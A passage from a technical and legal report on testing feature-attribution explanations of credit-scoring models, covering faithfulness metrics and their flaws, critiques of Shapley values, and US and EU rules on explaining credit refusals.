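A list of reasons has no amounts to check. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for such lists in 2020, originally for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the analyst resets the listed factors *R*. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only those factors and resets everything else:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

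A good list has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. The table shows the results of both tests for three possible two-factor lists. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the reference applicant has a 1 per cent risk of default.

| List | Comprehensiveness | Score with only these factors | Sufficiency | Risk of default after resetting the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 36% |
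| Delinquency, utilisation | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 11% |
| Utilisation, history | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 71% |

The pair delinquency and utilisation has the higher comprehensiveness because resetting utilisation removes the whole joint penalty. It scores poorly on sufficiency because utilisation adds nothing unless the history is short. Delinquency and inquiries, the top two features by Shapley value, give the best sufficiency score.

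The difference matters to the applicant, who at the earlier cutoff of 15 per cent would be approved after correcting delinquency and utilisation but not after correcting delinquency and inquiries. Delinquency and inquiries are still the better answer if the lender wants to identify the two factors that together, without the others, would have produced the highest risk.

### Testing a ranking

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking. For deletion, the analyst resets the features one at a time, highest attribution first, and records the score after each step. For insertion, the analyst starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order. If *Sₖ* contains the top *k* features, the areas under the two curves are

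$$\mathrm{DEL} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d} c_k\,s(x^{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d} c_k\,s(x^{S_k})$$

with *cₖ* equal to one half at the two ends and 1 elsewhere. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, utilisation, history | 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 3.81 | 4.69 |
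| Utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history | 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Utilisation, history, delinquency, inquiries | 9.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0 | 4.56 | 3.94 |

No order of the four factors scores better than the top row on insertion or better than the middle row on deletion. The bottom row ranks the factors by their individual effects, but its second deletion is history, which has no effect once utilisation has been deleted.

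The prediction-gap measures use random noise instead of resets. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the score when the analyst adds noise to the top *k* features, and the gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the average change when the noise goes to all the others:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|,\ x' \text{ perturbs } S_k; \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl|s(x)-s(x'')\bigr|,\ x'' \text{ perturbs the rest}$$

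PGI and PGU are usually averaged over several values of *k*. A high PGI and a low PGU indicate a faithful explanation. Because both metrics use absolute changes, a rise in the model's output counts as much as an equal fall.

PGI depends heavily on the size of the noise. In the earlier model, the utilisation threshold is 80 per cent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it removes the joint penalty 42 per cent of the time for an applicant at 81 per cent with a short history, so the average change in score is about 1.7. For a similar applicant at 95 per cent, it almost never removes the penalty, and the average change is about 0.005. PGI would therefore make utilisation look irrelevant to the second applicant's score, although it contributes equally to both.

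### Different claims or unreliable tests

Every figure for resets in the four-factor example is exact, so none of these disagreements comes from sampling error. Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreements by describing each test as a choice of comparisons, an assessment of each comparison, and a rule for combining the assessments.

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
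| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Change matches the attributions | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of one size reset | Change tracks the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Listed factors reset | Large fall | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | All other factors reset | Small fall | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High score | Average |
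| PGI | Noise on top features | Large change | Average |
| PGU | Noise on other features | Small change | Average |

They also construct a four-feature function for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation best. Switching on a feature never lowers this function's output, so the metrics can disagree even when the model is monotone.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests share one idea of faithfulness but check different claims. Comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction depended on the listed features, and sufficiency checks whether those features were enough to produce it. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim it makes, and they apply this argument to credit notices.

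Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) conclude in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that four faithfulness tests, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, are too unreliable for real use. They checked the tests on decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly. They trained the trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one set with black backgrounds and one with textured ones. A tree makes each prediction by following a path of yes-or-no questions about single pixels, so they treated the pixels on that path as a perfect explanation. All four tests scored this explanation as less than perfect, and even the best score was 30 per cent away from the expected value.

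The experiment is less decisive than it looks because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted the pixels by impurity, which measures how well a question sorted the training images. Infidelity compares the weights with a different quantity, the amount by which changing the pixels would change this prediction. A working infidelity test should therefore penalise these weights, even though they identify the right pixels.

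Other papers give better evidence that faithfulness tests can be unreliable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that can outscore leading methods on existing tests. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two highlighted regions on the same image, one much larger than necessary. Both had a deletion score of 0.118, and the oversized region had the slightly better insertion score, 0.986 against 0.981. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves that insertion favours larger regions when the explanation marks each part of an image as either in or out. When explanations are lists of reasons, analysts can avoid this problem by comparing only lists of the same length.

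Matching the test to the claim is necessary, then, but a matching test can still give wrong answers.

### The replacement value

The result can depend on the replacement value chosen for each reset. In the four-factor example, suppose the analyst replaces an applicant's history with that of a random person from a population in which 60 per cent have a short history. The joint penalty then disappears only 40 per cent of the time, so the comprehensiveness of delinquency and history falls from 7 to 4.6, below the 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries.

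In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They replaced the pixels each method ranked highest with zeros, averages, noise, shuffled pixels and other values. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed substantially depending on which replacement they used.

They also prove that the problem arises in linear models. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by its weight times its value, so the second feature matters more (5 against 3). Adding the same random noise to either feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the first matters more. The two changes therefore favour different families of attribution methods, even though linear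 models are easy to understand.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, included a random ranking as a control. They trained a network to classify breast scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested heat maps on 116 scans. They hid image patches by filling them with black, with white or with the darkest value in the image, or by masking attention so that the network skipped them. The black and white fills used brightness values outside the range of the data. The table shows deletion areas for the random ranking and three heat-map methods.

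| Replacement | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The random ranking did almost as well as the best methods and better than HiResCAM with black patches, but all three methods clearly beat it with attention masking. Without the random control, the black-patch scores would have looked like evidence that every method was about equally good. The black-patch test clearly failed, but the order of the methods may not hold for stronger models because the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time.

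### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Black patches probably fail because they create images unlike anything in the training data. The prediction can then fall because the image is strange, whichever patches are missing. Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images were from normal ones and found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, because insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values. Deletion starts from the real image, and most of its score came from fairly natural images. No replacement they tested both removed the information and kept the images natural.

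When top-ranked features are removed from a model's inputs, its accuracy may fall only because the altered inputs differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address this problem. They removed the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trained a new model on the altered data, and measured how much accuracy fell. The altered test inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on. They report that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test.

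Because ROAR retrains the network, however, it measures whether the remaining data can replace a feature, which may differ from how much the original network relied on it. Take the earlier case in which high utilisation and short history always occur together, and suppose the lender's network uses only utilisation. After the analyst removes utilisation, a new network can learn to use history and predict just as well. ROAR would then suggest that utilisation was unimportant, although the original network used nothing else. The test is useful for choosing what data to collect, but it doesn't show why a particular model refused an applicant.

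*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes training the model from the start on the kind of altered input the test will use, so that the test and the explanation concern the same model. This isn't possible for a model already in use, but a lender can still avoid the worst inputs by taking replacement values from real applicants and resetting related fields together.

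### Explanations optimised for the test

If insertion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best explanation would be the one with the highest insertion score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow this reasoning and train a network to produce rankings with high insertion scores. They report that its explanations also do well on other measures, including sensitivity to small changes in the input.

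Their argument that this gives the best list at every length assumes that the best list of *n* features is always part of the best list of *n* + 1. This is false in the four-factor example. The best pair to keep is delinquency and inquiries, with a score of 5.5, but the best three are delinquency, utilisation and history, with a score of 7, so no single ranking gives both lists.

A more serious problem is that a method can score well on insertion even when its heat maps are scattered fragments. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with an optimiser that searches directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, it scored 0.729 with one network and 0.849 with another, while the best established methods scored 0.487 and 0.566.

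To find out where the high scores came from, they tested the networks' channels, which are groups of internal units that respond to particular patterns. For each original image, they switched off the channels that most supported the prediction, one at a time, until the predicted probability had halved, and then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised explanations kept 79 and 82 per cent of their scores, compared with 36 to 46 per cent for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method's score.

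The optimiser had found sets of pixels that produced the right prediction through different channels from those the network used on the full image. In a related test, it could make the networks predict a chosen class from an entirely black image for at least 92.8 per cent of the classes tried. Zhang and McMillan then restricted the optimiser so that it could not push the internal activations away from their original values. The share of the score that survived fell to 36 and 42 per cent, while the insertion scores, at 0.512 and 0.590, stayed above those of the established methods.

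The channel test ranks methods but does not set a pass mark, and a similar test on a transformer network did not clearly separate the optimised explanations from two ordinary methods. In the deletion test, the optimised rankings had the worst deletion areas on both ImageNet networks. Analysts should therefore evaluate an explainer on a different test from the one they used to tune it.

Even without such tuning, a higher score can be credited to the wrong cause. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference to the input. Recent versions use image-generating networks to produce curved paths, and the papers introducing them reported large gains over a straight path from a black image. These versions also changed the reference, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) found that most of the improvement came from dropping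 the black image. The study kept the straight path but averaged over 16 references of random noise. Across six combinations of dataset and classifier, this gave a mean deletion area of 0.090 (lower is better), against 0.136 for the better of two curved-path versions and 0.264 for the black reference.

Another test was whether each explanation changed when it was requested for a different class. One old method produced nearly identical maps for the predicted class and a random one, with a similarity of 0.9999. It still placed its highest-scoring pixel on the correct object 78 per cent of the time, because it traced outlines regardless of the classifier's behaviour.

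### Language models

For language models, the features are words or word fragments, and deleting them can leave text that nobody would write. Some tests therefore use soft removal, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measure how much the model's prediction changes.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this procedure rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On film reviews, random attributions kept an average of 80 words, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random attributions did better on soft sufficiency, scoring 0.132 against 0.032 to 0.089 for the six methods, because they left more of the review in the model's input.

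Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution *aᵢ* to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the *m* words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan then repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this control, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and Mistral, but the advantage of the real methods depended on π. On short film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random attributions on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50 to 65 per cent of the words. Some beat them on comprehensiveness from about 60 per cent. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needed more context than a few words provide or whether the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results give little support for explaining a language model's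 answer with a list of three or four words.

Removal tests are also harder to interpret for long answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations by removing the source sentences they credit and asking the model to write again. Removal had a limited effect for every method, because the model could produce plausible text from what it had learned in training. A small change may therefore mean that the model had another source for the same content, not that it ignored the removed sentences the first time.

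### Theoretical objections to Shapley values

Some critics argue that Shapley-type attributions can mislead even when computed exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are linear in the model's output and complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the reference. The theorems show that, for flexible models such as neural networks, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input.

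A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the reference has a utilisation of 20 per cent and the applicant 90 per cent. In model A, the log-odds rise steadily by 2 between these points. In model B, they rise by 3 up to a utilisation of 80 per cent and then fall by 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 2 in both models. Yet reducing utilisation to 80 per cent would lower the applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B.

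Sarpong and Commey cite this work as showing that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable, and they respond that choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. The theorems themselves show only that the way Shapley values divide the gap may give no information about a different question, not that the division is incorrect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question precisely and then running the model to answer it. Here, the lender could rescore the applicant at 80 per cent. The result is also a worst case over all the models that a flexible design allows. Model B is impossible if the lender requires that the risk never fall as utilisation rises.

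*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The paper presents classifiers for which irrelevant features have larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has a delinquency or a short history, and the four combinations of these two features are equally common. An applicant with a delinquency and a long history is refused. Delinquency alone guarantees the refusal, so history is irrelevant by the logical definition. The overall refusal rate is 3/4. Learning about the long history first lowers the rate to 1/2, while learning about it after the delinquency changes nothing. Averaging these two changes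 gives history a value of −1/8, and the same calculation gives delinquency 3/8.

One reply is that −1/8 is correct as a statement about averages, because a long history does make refusal less likely when we don't know whether the person has a delinquency. Another reply changes the value function. If *v(S)* is 1 when the features in *S* guarantee the refusal and 0 otherwise, delinquency gets 1 and history gets 0. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Letoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It attributes the problem to the value functions used in earlier work and keeps the Shapley formula. For a neural network, however, it is computationally hard to check that a set of features guarantees the output for every value of the other features.

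For a refused applicant, the logical definition is close to a strict form of sufficiency. It would be the right standard for the claim that a delinquency was enough for refusal whatever else was in the record, but too strict for a statement about how much each factor raised the risk.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

1. **State the claim in a form that could be false.** "Correcting these two factors would lower the score more than correcting any other two" and "these two factors alone produce a higher score than any other two" are different claims, and in the four-factor example no list satisfies both.

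2. **Choose the test that matches the claim.** Comprehensiveness fits the claim about correcting factors, and sufficiency fits the claim about factors acting alone. If the claim is that the listed factors have the largest Shapley values, neither test fits, and the analyst should compare the list with exact or very precisely estimated values for the same model and reference.

3. **Repeat the test with several replacement values.** For a credit model these might be an approved applicant near the cutoff, a typical approved applicant, and a sample of real approved applicants. The analyst should reset related fields together and, for PGI and PGU, try several noise levels.

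4. **Compare the result with random lists of the same length.** In the four-factor example, a random pair has an average comprehensiveness of 6.1. Delinquency and inquiries score 5.5, so they do worse than chance on this test. Kept alone, they give a score of 5.5, compared with an average of 3.4 for random pairs.

5. **Run the test on models with known answers.** In an additive scorecard, each factor's effect is the same in every combination, so correct attributions should have zero infidelity, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency should favour the same list. If they don't, the fault lies in the test or the code. The analyst should then add a joint penalty of known size, because an additive model can't reveal how the test handles interactions.

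6. **Report the spread.** The report should give the score for each replacement value and the range across applicants, next to the random control. An average over replacement values could hide that a list beat the random lists with one replacement and lost to them with another. If developers tuned the explainer on one of the tests, the report should say so and include a test they did not use.

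## What the law requires of explanations for credit decisions

The law determines part of what a lender's explanation must cover. Refused applicants in the United States have a right to the main reasons for the refusal, and applicants in the European Union have a right to an explanation of how an automated system used their data. Neither legal system prescribes an attribution method, so lenders have to work out which calculations would satisfy the rules.

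### Principal reasons in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US statute against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender that refuses a complete application must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must either give the principal reasons, meaning the factors on which the lender based its decision, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't specific enough.

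The CFPB also publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, and the Act protects lenders from liability when they follow the commentary in good faith. *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the notice can name only factors scored in that system.

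This requirement rules out some attributions. Conditional filling can give credit to a factor that the model does not use, like the card balance in the earlier example. A notice that named the balance would then give a reason that the model never scored. Marginal filling avoids this error. Averaging over retrained networks can cause the same error if some of them use a factor that the deployed network does not.

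The lender also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its connection with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice can conflict with the duty to disclose every principal reason. If six factors contributed almost equally to a refusal, a list of four would omit two, and the commentary doesn't specify how much a factor must contribute to count as principal. Since the limit of four is only advice, the lender is probably safer listing all six.

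A notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lawful notice may therefore give the applicant little idea of what to change.

#### Decisions with several stages

Many lenders combine a scoring model with fixed rules or human review, and the reasons they give must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the model but an underwriter refuses the loan, the lender must name the factors the underwriter reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and the underwriter then refuses, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a fixed rule triggers an automatic refusal, such as one for bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. Attributions for the model's score would be irrelevant to that refusal.

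A lender can't cite missing information as its reason for refusing an application if it has enough other information to decide. But neural networks often have an input that records whether a field is blank, and that input could get the highest attribution. The lender would then have to disclose the missing information as a principal reason under one comment, even though another comment prohibits this. It could avoid the conflict by asking for the information before scoring the application, or by training the network without such inputs.

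### The commentary's two methods for selecting reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. For each factor, the lender calculates the shortfall

$$\text{shortfall}_i = \bar p_i - p_i(x_i)$$

where *pᵢ(xᵢ)* is the applicant's points for factor *i* and *p̄ᵢ* is the average for a comparison group. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The comparison group can be applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can be all applicants.

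The choice of group can change the reasons. The table gives invented points for a refused applicant, with higher points being better.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 45 | 60 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of history | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Delinquency | 10 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 45 |
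| Inquiries | 25 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 25 |

In a notice with two reasons, the lender would list delinquency and length of history if it compared the applicant with people who narrowly passed, or delinquency and utilisation if it compared the applicant with all applicants. Under the commentary, the lender may use either method.

For a scorecard, each shortfall is also the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed and the comparison group as the background, so the two methods differ only in their comparison group. The commentary doesn't define how far "slightly above" the pass mark extends, so the lender has to choose this too. The averages can date from either the development or the use of the system, so a lender could still be comparing applicants with the population on which it built the scorecard.

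The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example, but doesn't define how similar they must be. This test is hard to apply to a neural network whose factors interact. In the four-factor example, the effect of utilisation depends on the length of the history, so utilisation has no separate score to compare with an average. A lender has to choose a substitute for the factor's points before it can judge whether the results are similar.

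### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

When a lender uses a credit score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, listed in order of their effect. The limit rises to five if the number of recent inquiries is one of those factors.

The FCRA is stricter than Regulation B in one respect, because the key factors must be in the right order as well as correctly identified. Under Regulation B, a set of principal reasons can be correct even if nobody has verified their order. In the four-factor example, utilisation and history have equal Shapley values, so a score provider that used Shapley values would have no basis for putting one before the other.

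Key factors and principal reasons may also describe different models. Suppose a lender's neural network combines a credit bureau's score with income and employment data. The key factors explain the bureau's score, but the lender must give the principal reasons for its refusal, which might have depended mostly on income. The CFPB commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA.

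### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB applied these duties to complex algorithms in two circulars. In the first, from May 2022, it told lenders they couldn't use an algorithm so complex or opaque that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In the second, from September 2023, it said lenders couldn't tick the closest item on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if that item didn't reflect the actual reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

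In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The CFPB didn't dispute the circulars' legal analysis in the notice. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, because the CFPB was still deciding which documents to keep.

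The withdrawal removed the clearest official statement about validating post-hoc explanations, but the statute, Regulation B and the commentary remain in place. FinRegLab (2026), a non-profit research group, points out that lenders using machine learning still have to explain their principal reasons specifically and accurately. It suggests that lenders check the reliability of each explanation technique in the setting where they use it.

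The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes. The rule removed the effects test, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes reserved for particular groups. None of these changes affects adverse action notices.

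Attributions are still relevant to discrimination cases. The amended rule still prohibits a lender from intentionally using a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and Cooley notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects alone.

### Guidance on validating models

Bank regulators also issue guidance to banks on managing the risk of errors in their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

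The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, so it applies to a neural network that predicts default. It isn't binding, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management, and an inaccurate adverse action notice could be such a violation.

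Validation should assess a model's reliability and limitations, and should usually take place before the bank first uses the model. It includes a check of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions and data. The Federal Reserve suggests that, for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its underlying theory. A bank could use feature attributions for this check. The guidance doesn't specify which measures to use or what results would be acceptable.

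The explainer might count as a model under the guidance, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits this definition, since it estimates attributions by regression. If so, a bank should validate the explainer separately from the network it explains. The same principles apply to software bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

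In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for AI. It covers credit decisions, among other uses, but a footnote says it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems and that the April principles apply to other models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when assessing a use's risk. The framework creates no new requirements and doesn't change banks' existing legal duties.

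### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the EU, the relevant rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice settled who must provide this information in credit scoring and what it must contain.

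#### The SCHUFA ruling

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that an agency producing a score is itself making an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the agency would owe them no explanation and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

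#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In the second case (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so that the person can understand and challenge the decision.

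Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. Disclosing a network's weights, or the Shapley formula with the applicant's numbers filled in, would therefore not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion favours a different kind of explanation from a list of the largest attributions. In the four-factor example, correcting the two factors with the largest Shapley values would not get the applicant approved, but correcting delinquency and utilisation would. An explanation of the kind the Court described would have to report the effect of such changes, which the lender can find by rerunning the model with the changed data.

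Dun & Bradstreet Austria also objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't refuse on that ground alone. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose.

#### The Consumer Credit Directive

The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives consumers a more specific right. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. EU countries had to apply the directive's rules from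 20 November 2026.

The lender must tell a refused consumer about these rights if the assessment involved automated processing. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Directive applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid giving an explanation by having an employee approve each result. The staff who handle reviews also need explanations they understand well enough to question.

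#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that the lenders using them can interpret the output, and must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments published in July 2026, reports that these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to a system placed on the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so a lender's existing network could remain exempt for years.

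Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation using it. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The start date of this right is open to dispute. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, and the postponed obligations are in a different chapter, so the right arguably kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 and already applies. A lender could reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that no credit model counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

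The dispute probably makes little difference to consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and most people refused a loan can rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Accuracy without a numerical standard

The table compares the properties that the main texts require of an explanation.

| Text | Accuracy | Specificity | Intelligibility |
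|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Factors actually considered or scored | Specific reasons, with no principal reason left out | Advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help |
| FCRA key factors | Factors that lowered the score, in order of effect | Up to four, or five with inquiries | No separate test for key factors |
| US model risk guidance (not binding) | Validation of the model's reliability | No rule for individual decisions | Interpretability measures suggested for some models |
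| GDPR, as interpreted by the Court | Procedure and principles actually applied | How the person's own data led to the result | Concise, transparent and intelligible |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Must explain the actual assessment | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Must explain the system's actual role | Main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |

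None of these texts sets a numerical standard for stability or faithfulness. The numbers in the US notice rules concern deadlines and the number of reasons to list. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the wording and purpose of the US rules require faithful reasons but don't determine how to test for faithfulness. A lender therefore has to choose a test and justify it.

Stability matters under the notice rules because they require accuracy, and a list of reasons that changes with the random seed will sometimes be wrong. The rules don't require stability separately, and no rule specifies how often a lender's sampling may produce a wrong list.

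Regulation B excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors in notices if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to prevent them and corrects those it finds. In the four-factor example, sampling ten random orders gives the wrong top two factors about a third of the time. A lender that knew this and could have sampled a hundred orders would find it hard to rely on that exception.

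## Producing reasons for declined credit from a neural network

### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard divides each feature into categories and gives every category a fixed number of points. Lenders often derive the points from the category's weight of evidence (WoE), which measures how much more common the category is among defaulters than among other borrowers:

$$\mathrm{WoE} = \ln\frac{\text{share of defaulters in the category}}{\text{share of non-defaulters in the category}}$$

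Suppose 30 per cent of past defaulters had a card utilisation above 80 per cent, against 10 per cent of other borrowers. The weight of evidence (WoE) of that category is ln 3, or 1.10. If a logistic regression gives utilisation a coefficient of 0.8, the category adds 0.88 to an applicant's log-odds of default. If this is the worst category and the best one subtracts 0.88, the applicant's log-odds are 1.76 higher than they would be in the best category. The lender calculates this difference for every feature and sends the applicant a standard phrase, called a reason code, for each of the largest.

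The official commentary's examples measure an applicant's lost points from an average score, but many lenders measure them from the maximum score. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with large banks, one advantage of the maximum is that the lender doesn't have to adjust the comparison when it changes the passing score.

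Either comparison works because a scorecard is additive:

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j), \qquad \text{loss}_j = g_j(x_j) - g_j(r_j)$$

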